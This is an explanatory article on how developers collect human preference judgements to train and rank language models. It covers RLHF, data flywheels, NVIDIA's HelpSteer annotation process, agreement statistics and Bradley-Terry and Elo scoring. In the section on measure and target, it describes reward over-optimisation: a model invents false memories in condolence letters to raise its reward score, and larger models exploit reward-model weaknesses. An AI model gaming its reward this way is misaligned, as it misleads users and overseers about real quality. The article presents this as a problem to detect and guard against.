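# Human preference data for language models: subjective evaluation and the data flywheel

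## What subjective evaluation is, and the cycle built on it

A language model is a program that replies to a user's text, called the prompt, with text of its own, called the response. Some responses are plainly right or wrong, but much of what people want from a model, such as a kind tone or a clear explanation, has no answer key. To find out whether a model provides it, developers ask people which response they prefer, a method called subjective evaluation. People's answers are human preference data, which developers use both to measure a model and to train it. Some companies keep repeating a cycle that engineers call a data flywheel, in which they release a model, gather judgements of its responses, train a successor on those judgements and release the successor.

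### Checkable and subjective tasks

If a user asks for 17 times 24, a few lines of code can check whether the response gives 408. Code can also check answers to harder tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA's account of two of its open language models, describes a training set of 2,847 problems from past programming olympiads, each with its own test program. A computer compiles and runs the model's solution and scores it 1 for full credit or 0 for anything less, so nobody has to read the solution or form an opinion about it.

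Suppose a user writes that a colleague's father has died and asks for help with a condolence letter. The model writes two letters, one short and plain, the other longer and warmer, with an offer to take over some of the colleague's work. Both are grammatical and contain no false statements. There is no correct condolence letter to compare them with, and a program that counted words or searched for "sorry" would miss most of what matters. Yet many people would prefer to receive one letter over the other.

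*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a study of how rewards improve language models, makes a similar distinction. It calls a task verifiable when one can measure correctness objectively against a definitive answer, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. Plainer terms for the two are "checkable" and "subjective".

A single request often combines requirements that code can check with others that need subjective judgment. A user might ask for a sincere-sounding letter of under 150 words, and a program can check only the length. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Code can check the first letters but cannot judge how good the poem is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind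 of training, advises developers to make tasks checkable wherever they can, but says this mostly does not work for open-ended helpfulness.

Developers ask people to compare responses because judging is easier than writing. Few people can write a good condolence letter on demand, but far more can tell which of two is better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage over other techniques where people can easily say how they feel about a response but would struggle to turn that feeling into rules for a program. However, a comparison shows only that one letter is better than the other, and as Lambert points out, both may be good or both may be bad.

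### How a model learns from judgements

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a request for a condolence letter, it might continue with more requests, as though the page were a list of writing exercises. The later stages of training that turn it into a usable assistant are called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known recipe, a three-step process used at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

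The first is fine-tuning on examples, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good responses to prompts, and trained the model to imitate those responses on about 13,000 prompts. For the letter, a person writes one they would be content to send, and training makes the model more likely to write letters like it.

The second step produces a reward model. Annotators (people recruited to judge responses under written guidelines) ranked several responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained a separate model to predict their choices. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, with higher numbers for responses that people are predicted to like more. It is used in place of the annotators because the next step needs scores for far more responses than they could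 read. The scoring is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that converts wins and losses into scores.

Reinforcement learning, the third step, is training by trial and error. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody supplies a correct letter at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for it had no human labels. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If a test program does the scoring instead of a reward model, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the learning works in much the same way.

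Annotators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model the same size as GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

### Where the method came from

Psychologists used paired comparison long before language models existed. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to derive a measurement scale from many judgements between two things, such as two weights held in the hand or two statements about capital punishment. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula for paired comparisons in 1952.

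Through the 2010s several groups tried to train software agents on human ratings or rankings, mostly on small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to modern neural networks, training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained against it. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. With about an hour of human time, the method taught an agent to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a scoring rule for that by hand. When people kept supplying judgements during training, the agent did not get the chance to exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

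Researchers then applied the method to text, at first mainly to summaries. In 2022, OpenAI extended it to general assistants with InstructGPT, as did Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, whose annotators held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, at the end of that year.

### Human judgements in 2026

Much of post-training now uses no preference data. Reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks has become a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), and it can improve even a strong model. Training on one set of expert-built software tasks raised Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software-engineering benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%. *What Broke & Why* explains that a grading program returns the same score every time at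 almost no cost, and that the developer knows exactly what it rewards. A reward model is an approximation, and the model being trained can exploit its errors.

Training on tasks with checkable answers doesn't help much with writing something like a condolence letter. One response has been to keep RLHF alongside that training. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained a reward model on its own public preference dataset, votes from the comparison website Chatbot Arena and newly collected judgements, then finished post-training with a stage of RLHF alone. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach for a smaller model that reads images, using correctness checks for tasks that have an answer and learned preference models for those that don't.

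NVIDIA's later Nemotron 3.5 Super gives a rough idea of the proportions. The company trained several specialist models, then taught a single final model to imitate each of them in its own field. One specialist, the "alignment teacher", learned mainly through RLHF, with some new preference data. It handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of imitation, behind the specialists in reasoning and in agentic work such as software engineering. In the second round, which focused on chat quality and vision, it handled 30%, the largest share of any teacher.

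Other developers have tried to do without most of the comparisons. They write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model, called an AI judge, grade each response against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends heavily on the quality of the grader. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave up the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the language model grades responses itself using rubrics, and its grading and writing are trained together. DeepSeek reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations.

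A rubric for the condolence letter might include whether it mentions the father by name and whether it offers any specific help. But somebody has to decide that these criteria make a letter good, and somebody should check that people would want to receive the letters that score well. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) presents a method that improved a model's creative writing with no human preference data in training. The researchers still used human readers to show the improvement, and those readers preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

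It is hard for outsiders to tell how much human preference data contributes to the strongest models, because the exact mix of data in the leading laboratories' latest models is not public. Lambert reports in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that AI-generated preference data performs about as well as human data in academic studies, but that these laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. On the available evidence, human judgements probably account for a smaller share of training than they did in 2022, but the case for using them to evaluate models has weakened much less.

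### The data flywheel

Preference data goes out of date because annotators judge the responses of one particular model. Further training changes the model's responses and their faults, so developers collect new data. A data flywheel is a repeated cycle in which a deployed model yields the data and judgements that its developer uses to train and select the next model.

1. The developer deploys a model, to the public or to a group of testers.
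2. It samples conversations from the traffic and filters out private details. Some of them will be requests for condolence letters.
3. It collects judgements. Annotators read a request with two possible responses and choose one. Ordinary users may add signals of their own, such as a thumbs-up.
4. It trains a reward model on these choices, or updates the old one.
5. It trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, often after some fine-tuning on good examples.
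6. It tests the new model against the current one, through fresh comparisons and sometimes through an A/B test, which gives the new model to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's.
7. If the new model does better, the developer deploys it, and its conversations supply the next turn.

Much of this was already present in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who were trying out an earlier InstructGPT, and they noted that comparison, reward modelling and reinforcement learning could be repeated continuously. Bai and colleagues repeated these steps roughly once a week, each time giving their annotators the new model. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a loop of deployment, feedback, retraining and evaluation for an agent that builds towers of objects on request.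 It was a proof of concept that started with 55,000 recorded episodes and ran the cycle twice.

A flywheel can run without public traffic. While training a chat specialist for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA ran several rounds of RLHF. After each round, it tested the model on internal benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and gathered data to address them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the cycle in a consumer product. It covers 15 versions of Meta's character chatbots, developed with annotators' preferences as the main reward.

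The data flywheel passes on whatever annotators reward in their judgements, including their mistakes, so one turn doesn't necessarily make the next easier. The name suggests that it does because a mechanical flywheel is a heavy wheel that stores the energy of every push.

### The same judgement as measure and as target

When a company asks its users to choose between two responses, it may train on their choices or use them only to compare models. Lambert finds examples of both. Problems start when a company uses the same choices for both training and comparison.

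Suppose annotators slightly prefer condolence letters that recall a fond memory of the dead man. The reward model learns this preference, and the language model, which has no information about him, starts to invent memories because they raise its score. A developer who tests the new model with the same reward model will see progress. A developer who goes back to the same annotators may well see progress too, since they never knew the man either. But the colleague who opens the letter will notice at once that the memories are false. When training keeps raising the reward model's score while real quality falls, researchers call it reward over-optimisation.

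To test whether higher reward scores reflected real improvement, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained language models against the first reward model and scored the results with the second, which was not used in that training. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, so some of the apparent improvement was specific to the reward model used in training. The problem seems to get worse with more capable language models. While working on *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA's developers observed that larger models exploit a reward model's weaknesses more often, especially when the reward model is the smaller of the two, so they built a larger reward model.

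The usual precaution is to hold some evidence out of training. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had not trained on. Annotators who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Nie and colleagues train against one reward model, add a second with a different design to choose between candidates, and then run an A/B test on real users.

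These checks catch different problems. A reward model trained on the other half of the data will expose quirks that come from the particular sample of comparisons. It will do little to expose a preference that all the annotators share, such as a fondness for invented memories, because that preference would be present in both halves.

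## How human judgements are collected

Collecting preference data starts with requests that people might make of a language model and ends with records of which responses other people preferred. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four steps: collecting prompts, generating responses, filtering the responses and asking people to label those that remain. Most companies keep their preference data private. Lambert notes that the largest recent public datasets of human preferences are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. NVIDIA has also published its guidelines for annotators and its rules for discarding data, so outsiders can follow an item through the whole process.

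### One item, from prompt to record

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected the requests for HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,476 items. The coding requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. In one, a user asked for a JavaScript program that would read a line of text, reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters within each word, and then insert each word's first letter between its other letters. The general and scientific requests came from WildChat, a newer collection of a million conversations, and the team sampled them to cover a range of topics and difficulty levels.

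Annotators flagged and skipped prompts that contained real personal information, called for more than 2,000 words, or asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. NVIDIA's example of a request for such advice is a user asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. A reward model trained only on this dataset therefore gets no direct training on some of the conversations where a bad response could do the most harm.

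For each remaining prompt, NVIDIA generated two responses, each from a different model in a pool of 17. Other developers compare responses from their own models, and some also filter the pairs. For Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues filter pairs by how much the two responses differ in length or number of emojis, because a reward model could otherwise learn to score replies by their emoji count instead of their quality.

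Three to five annotators then judged the two JavaScript programs independently. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, they rated each response from 1 to 5 on five attributes, explained its helpfulness in 50 to 250 words, and finally chose between the two. They could call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or declare neither valid, and they gave a short reason for the choice. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools.

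The dataset page for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* shows the finished record. It has seven fields, with the request and programs summarised here for length.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| domain | code |
| language | javascript_html_css |
| context | The user's request (in a longer conversation, all the earlier turns as well) |
| response1 | A program that reverses words and letters, inserts extra letters and rejects inputs of more than 20 words |
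| response2 | A program that reverses words and letters but inserts nothing, followed by a long explanation |
| overall_preference | −2 (response 1 is better) |
| individual_preference | −1, because response 1 "is closer to the expected result"; −3, because it "accurately and thoroughly followed the instruction"; −2, because response 2 "missed a part in the requirement" |

Negative scores favour response 1, and the overall score is the rounded average of the three individual scores. When an item has more than three judgements, NVIDIA keeps the three that agree best. If those three span more than two points, it discards the item. The scores for the JavaScript item span exactly two points, the widest spread allowed.

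The longer feedback on response 1 shows a factual disagreement that scores alone can hide. One annotator wrote that the code was fully correct. Another complained that the code didn't reverse the words or enforce the 20-word limit, though it does both.

### What each format records and loses

*Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of human feedback on generated text by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, defines feedback very broadly. A person sees a prompt and one or more responses and returns a number, an ordering, a comment or a correction. Each format records only part of the person's judgement. Suppose an annotator is judging the two condolence letters, one short and plain and the other longer and warmer.

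| Format | What the annotator does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks one letter | How much better it is, and whether either is good |
| Graded preference | Calls one letter "slightly" or "much" better | Whether either is good |
| Absolute rating | Scores each letter from 1 to 5 | Differences between letters with the same score |
| Ranking | Puts several letters in order | The size of the gaps between them |
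| Ratings on attributes | Scores warmth, clarity and accuracy separately | How much each attribute matters to the whole |
| Written reason | Explains the choice | A number to train on, and any influence the annotator didn't notice |
| Rewrite | Corrects the letter | Which of the changes mattered most |

According to Lambert, developers usually train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. One reason is that it is difficult to score a response in isolation. Fernandes and colleagues warn that reducing a complex piece of writing to one number can be an ill-defined task, and that the scores vary from person to person. They consider rankings easier to collect.

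Rankings also produce a lot of comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors rank between 4 and 9 responses to the same prompt. Ranking *K* responses gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. But those 36 pairs are much less informative than 36 separate judgements, because a contractor who misreads one response may get as many as eight pairs wrong.

Many projects combine formats. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, a 2026 study of answers to search queries, annotators check each response on its own for safety, factual grounding and correct format before comparing responses side by side. This keeps an unsafe response from winning because it is charming.

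Rewrites can also supply comparisons. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) pairs responses experts wrote or approved with model responses they rejected, which yields preference data without a separate round of annotation. But an expert's version may differ from the model's in many ways unrelated to the fault the expert was correcting. HelpSteer3 has a separate set of 14,461 items for edits, each with the original response and three pieces of written feedback on it.

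### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

Formats are hard to compare fairly when each dataset uses different prompts, responses and people. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by collecting ratings and preferences for the same responses. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose between the responses on the scale HelpSteer3 later used and gave a written reason.

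Three to five annotators judged each task. The researchers combined the three closest scores, a rule HelpSteer3 later followed, and excluded the 10% of tasks where those three were too far apart. For example, a task scored −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be excluded because its closest three scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. The researchers also dropped the 22% of samples whose average score rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

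Preferences closely followed the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference score and the difference in helpfulness. That figure probably overstates how well two independent measurements would agree, since annotators had rated the responses just before choosing between them. Preferences also separated some responses that would have been ties on ratings alone. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

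The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Preferences, without their strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with their strength | 92.7% |
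| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with their strength | 93.7% |

Most of these differences are small. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information it captures. The gap between 91.5% and 92.7% suggests that it is worth asking people how strongly they prefer a response and using their answers. Lambert notes that developers often discard this information, as Anthropic did in 2022 when it collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a winner and a loser.

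A reward model trained to write out an annotator's reasons along with its choice scored 88.1%, while one of the same type trained to give only the choice scored 90.0%. The researchers caution that their dataset was small and that the annotators wrote in no fixed format. The reasons were still useful for understanding the data. When a language model sorted them by topic, 77.5% were about helpfulness, 61.4% about correctness and 23.6% about length. These figures cover only what annotators chose to mention, which may not be everything that influenced them.

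### How guidelines define "better"

Annotators asked only "Which is better?" have to decide what counts. Guidelines specify much of this in advance. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators had to prioritize following instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. They chose "much better" if one response was correct and the other wrong, and "slightly better" if the differences were minor or a matter of personal taste. If the responses seemed tied in every other respect, they chose the shorter one.

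These rules work well for a question about photosynthesis, one of NVIDIA's worked examples, but less well for a condolence letter. If two letters both do what the user asked and contain no errors, the annotator can compare them only on formatting and clarity. Warmth isn't on the list. Under these rules, an annotator who considers the letters equal on the listed criteria should slightly prefer the shorter, plainer one, even if the grieving colleague would rather receive the other.

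Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators should put overall helpfulness first and base the strength of a preference on the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. They should also weigh mistakes by importance instead of counting them. For example, if a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England with the right date and city, because the user asked for the winner.

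Other projects leave more to the annotator's judgement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, asked participants which response they would prefer to receive. Its instructions avoided suggesting that more personalised responses were better. Nie and colleagues ask which reply is more engaging, which suits a character chatbot but not a task like writing a condolence letter.

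The guidelines can also depend on what the judgements are for. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data for InstructGPT, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The same person could therefore choose different responses to the same prompt in the two phases.

Projects also have to decide whether to allow ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included an "about the same" option. NVIDIA left it out of both HelpSteer datasets because it wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. But annotators who have to choose may still see no difference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, some picked a response and then wrote that the two were equally good. In the 22% of samples that averaged to zero, the annotators' forced choices roughly cancelled out. A tie option lets a single annotator record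 that they saw no difference, which forced choices reveal only when several annotators' answers are combined.

### Static and interactive annotation

The JavaScript request was a single message, but many conversations have several turns. Nie and colleagues describe two ways to judge them. In static annotation, an annotator reads a finished conversation and evaluates only the final response or responses. In interactive annotation, the annotator chats with the character in real time and evaluates its responses after every turn.

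With either method, Meta's annotators answer set questions about a response, choose the more engaging of two, or rewrite a poor one. The set questions always include whether the character refused a reasonable request and whether it fell back on a stock phrase. In a separate interactive task, annotators gently challenge characters to see whether they stay in character. They tag any response that doesn't fit the character's description, and write a better one if both responses offered fail.

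Static annotation lets a developer use conversations that real users had, and several people can judge exactly the same response. However, the annotator didn't start the conversation and has to guess what the user wanted. Reuse can also make conversations slightly incoherent. NVIDIA didn't want ChatGPT's text in HelpSteer3, so it kept the users' messages and had other models write new replies in between. In one Python conversation in the dataset, the user asks for a correction to a line beginning `tasks_B`, but no such line appears earlier, presumably because it was in the ChatGPT reply that NVIDIA replaced. A manual check of around a hundred conversations before annotation suggested that such unnatural exchanges were rare.

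In interactive annotation, the annotator knows exactly what they meant by each message and can see where a reply leads. Lambert explains that the conversation normally continues from the preferred response, so each choice also shapes what follows. When Meta compares two versions of a model, it picks the response to continue from at random, so that the conversation history doesn't favour either version. Lambert also asks whether people should judge replies to their own prompts at all, since they may reward a model for agreeing with them. Having someone else judge would avoid this, but it would make a live conversation impractical.

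Interactive judgements were harder to predict than static ones in Meta's data. The last in a series of four reward models matched 74.6% of static judgements but only 65.0% of interactive ones. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from less consistent judging and how much from more varied conversations.

### Who does the judging, and what it costs

Annotators may be crowd workers who pick up short tasks online, contractors who stay with a project for longer, or specialists in a subject. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies whether AI agents reveal private information, recruited crowd workers through the platform Prolific. They read the guidelines, saw one practice example and judged six items per assignment. The MultiPref dataset, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, used both crowd workers and experts. Each of its 10,461 items has two judgements from each group. Experts needed a graduate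 degree in the relevant field.

OpenAI found its 40 or so InstructGPT contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and gave them a screening test. To save money, it had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. The contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, an average of about 800 prompts per person, so each contractor's tastes and misunderstandings had a large effect on the data.

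More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project. With three to five judgements for each published item, they averaged roughly 20 to 30 judgements each. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge scientific questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge non-English conversations. OpenAI's contractors each compared many responses to a prompt, while NVIDIA collected several people's judgements of a single pair.

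A larger workforce can still be unrepresentative. About 85% of HelpSteer3's annotators for general questions were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The largest groups of code annotators were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%).

The company that manages the annotators may also affect how strong their stated preferences are. Scale AI's annotators, who handled the general, scientific and coding items, most often called one response "better". Translated, a language-services company, managed the multilingual items, and its annotators' overall scores clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but they also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. In either case, comparing preference strengths across the two groups is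 risky.

Lambert estimates that even a relatively small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, typically with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers can expect to throw away more of the early batches, because annotators and developers are still working out what the instructions mean. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Lambert thinks it likely that developers spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model, partly because a team needs its training and testing systems ready before the first batch arrives.

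### Checking the work

Some checks take place before the main collection starts. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on generated video, had five professional annotators independently rate a pilot batch of 200 pairs. They then discussed their disagreements and repeated the process until their level of agreement stabilised. During the main collection, 5% of the pairs were hidden attention checks, and the researchers discarded all data from any annotator who failed them.

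Written reasons let reviewers check annotators' work. For *PrivacyAlign*, a language model read every explanation and flagged vague ones. The researchers then manually reviewed the annotators with many flags and removed those whose work was poor, along with all their submissions. They also removed clearly rushed judgements. After an annotator chose an answer, the form showed an AI-written comparison of the two responses and let the annotator change that answer. The order matters because an annotator who read the comparison first might simply adopt its view.

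Researchers can also check consistency by showing people the same item twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants judge 75 comparisons again after three days, and they chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. The paper then tested models only on the stronger preferences. It had already removed 151 of the 972 judgements in its main study because of failed attention checks, incomplete responses or other irregularities.

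The most common check is overlap, which means giving the same item to several people. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but people who guess will agree some of the time too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Because it corrects for chance, kappa can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well AI judges assess whether responses follow instructions, two annotators judged each response and agreed 92% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.67. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 76% of the time, as can happen when most responses get the same verdict. A third person made spot checks and resolved disagreements through discussion.

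Published agreement figures also depend on which judgements researchers removed before calculating them. HelpSteer2-Preference measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was a moderate 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three closest judgements on each item and dropped items with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they also removed near-ties. Some of that increase is inevitable, because discarding disagreements raises the agreement among the remaining judgements. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 reports 0.890 after similar filtering. The filtered figures don't measure how often two annotators would agree on a new item, or show whether the discarded disagreements were mistakes or real differences in taste.

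Having several annotators judge each item multiplies the cost, so Nie and colleagues tested whether the overlap was worth paying for. Three annotators judged each conversation in a set from Meta's users. The researchers trained one reward model on only the unanimous items, a second on every judgement, including contradictory ones, and a third on one randomly chosen judgement per item. Tested on unanimous items, all three models made the right choice about 71% of the time, up from 67% before training. Tested on single judgements, they scored between 59% and 60%, barely different from the untrained model's 59%. For a subjective quality like engagement, one judgement per item was good enough for training but too noisy for testing, where it hid most of the improvement.

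## How comparisons become scores and rewards

A preference record covers only two responses. A leaderboard needs one number for each language model, and reinforcement learning needs one for every response a model writes during training. Developers usually get both kinds of number from the Bradley-Terry model.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Suppose that each language model *i* has a positive strength γᵢ, and that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two models' combined strength:

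P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A model of strength 3 then beats a model of strength 2 in 60% of comparisons. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the strength, sᵢ = ln γᵢ, because it can take any value, positive or negative. Substituting exp(sᵢ) for γᵢ and dividing top and bottom by it gives the usual form:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give 50%.

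*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to derive the formula. A judge's impression of each item is its true score plus a random error, and the judge picks the item that makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the win probabilities match the formula exactly.

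Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A beats C at 9 to 4, or about 69% of the time. A leaderboard can therefore rank two models that nobody has compared directly, as long as other comparisons connect them.

### Fitting the scores

In practice the win counts are known and the scores are not. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each recorded outcome. Multiplying these together gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole record. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

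log-likelihood = Σ log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

The sum covers all the comparisons, and the fitted scores are those that maximize it. A computer starts with equal scores, then raises the score of any model that has won more often than the formula predicts and lowers the others. It stops when every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

For example, suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 62 of 100. No set of scores reproduces all three results, because the first two imply that A would beat C about 69 times. The best fit puts A 0.30 above B and B 0.30 above C. It predicts 57.4 wins for A against B and 64.6 against C, which add up to A's actual total of 122.

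*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that this procedure ranks the models in the same order as their win counts when every pair has met equally often. The procedure is more useful when some pairs have met more often than others, because it gives a model credit for facing strong opponents.

Adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, so the person fitting the scores has to fix a reference point, such as an average of zero. If a model has won all its comparisons, a higher score always fits its record better, so its estimate grows without limit. Fang and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores: however one divides the models into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten one in the other. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a test of how well models convert documents to web pages, keeps scores finite by adding a small penalty for extreme ones.

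### The 400-point scale and Elo ratings

Leaderboards usually multiply the fitted scores by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, to put them on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. With R for the rescaled score, the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
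| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Elo ratings share this curve but come from a different calculation. Instead of fitting all the results at once, the Elo system updates two ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In an Elo update, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 with K at 32. A wins the first comparison, so it gains 16 points and B loses 16. B wins the second and, because A was now the favourite, gains about 17.5 points while A loses the same amount. B finishes about 3 points ahead, although each model has won once. If B had won first and A second, A would have finished ahead. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to both results together would give A and B equal scores in either case.

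Elo ratings give recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. Most language models stay the same after release, and a leaderboard's operator has the full record of votes. LMSYS first used Elo ratings for Chatbot Arena, its website where users vote between responses from two anonymous models, but found that the ratings varied considerably. It tried averaging them over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, then switched to fitting all the models' ratings to all the votes at once. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS's announcement of the switch, reports more stable ratings and more precise confidence intervals.

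Later tests also favour the joint Bradley-Terry fit over Elo. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked at sets of three models in which most voters preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. On Arena's data, the Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order in 77.3% of the sets, compared with 68.2% for Elo.

A joint fit requires each name on the list to refer to one unchanging model. When Arena switched to a joint fit, it separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously combined. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. Arena cautioned that its users might also have changed between the two periods.

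### How precise a score is

Suppose a new model wins 60 of 100 comparisons with the current one. Its odds are 60 to 40, so its lead is 173.7 × ln(60/40), or about 70 points. Another 100 comparisons would probably give a somewhat different number. For *n* independent comparisons and a win rate *p*, the standard error of the lead, which measures this variation, is approximately:

standard error = 173.7 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

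The standard error here is about 35 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 70 points (1.96 standard errors) in each direction. The new model could be barely ahead or 140 points ahead, which corresponds to a win rate between about 50% and 70%.

At the same win rate, 10,000 comparisons would narrow the interval to about plus or minus 7 points, or a win rate between 59% and 61%. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many. Confirming a small lead therefore takes a very large number of comparisons. A 2-point lead means winning about 503 of every 1,000 comparisons, and narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points would take about 116,000 direct comparisons.

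On a full leaderboard, each score depends on results against many opponents, so the uncertainty has to be calculated for all the scores together. One method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws votes at random from the record, with repeats allowed, and refits the scores each time to see how much they vary. LMArena, as Arena was called for a time, later replaced this with a faster direct formula. *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of LMArena's public ranking software, includes an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131.

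Since November 2025, Arena has also published a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire intervals lie above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. These ranges account only for random error from sampling votes, so they would be just as narrow if the voters were unlike the people who will use the model.

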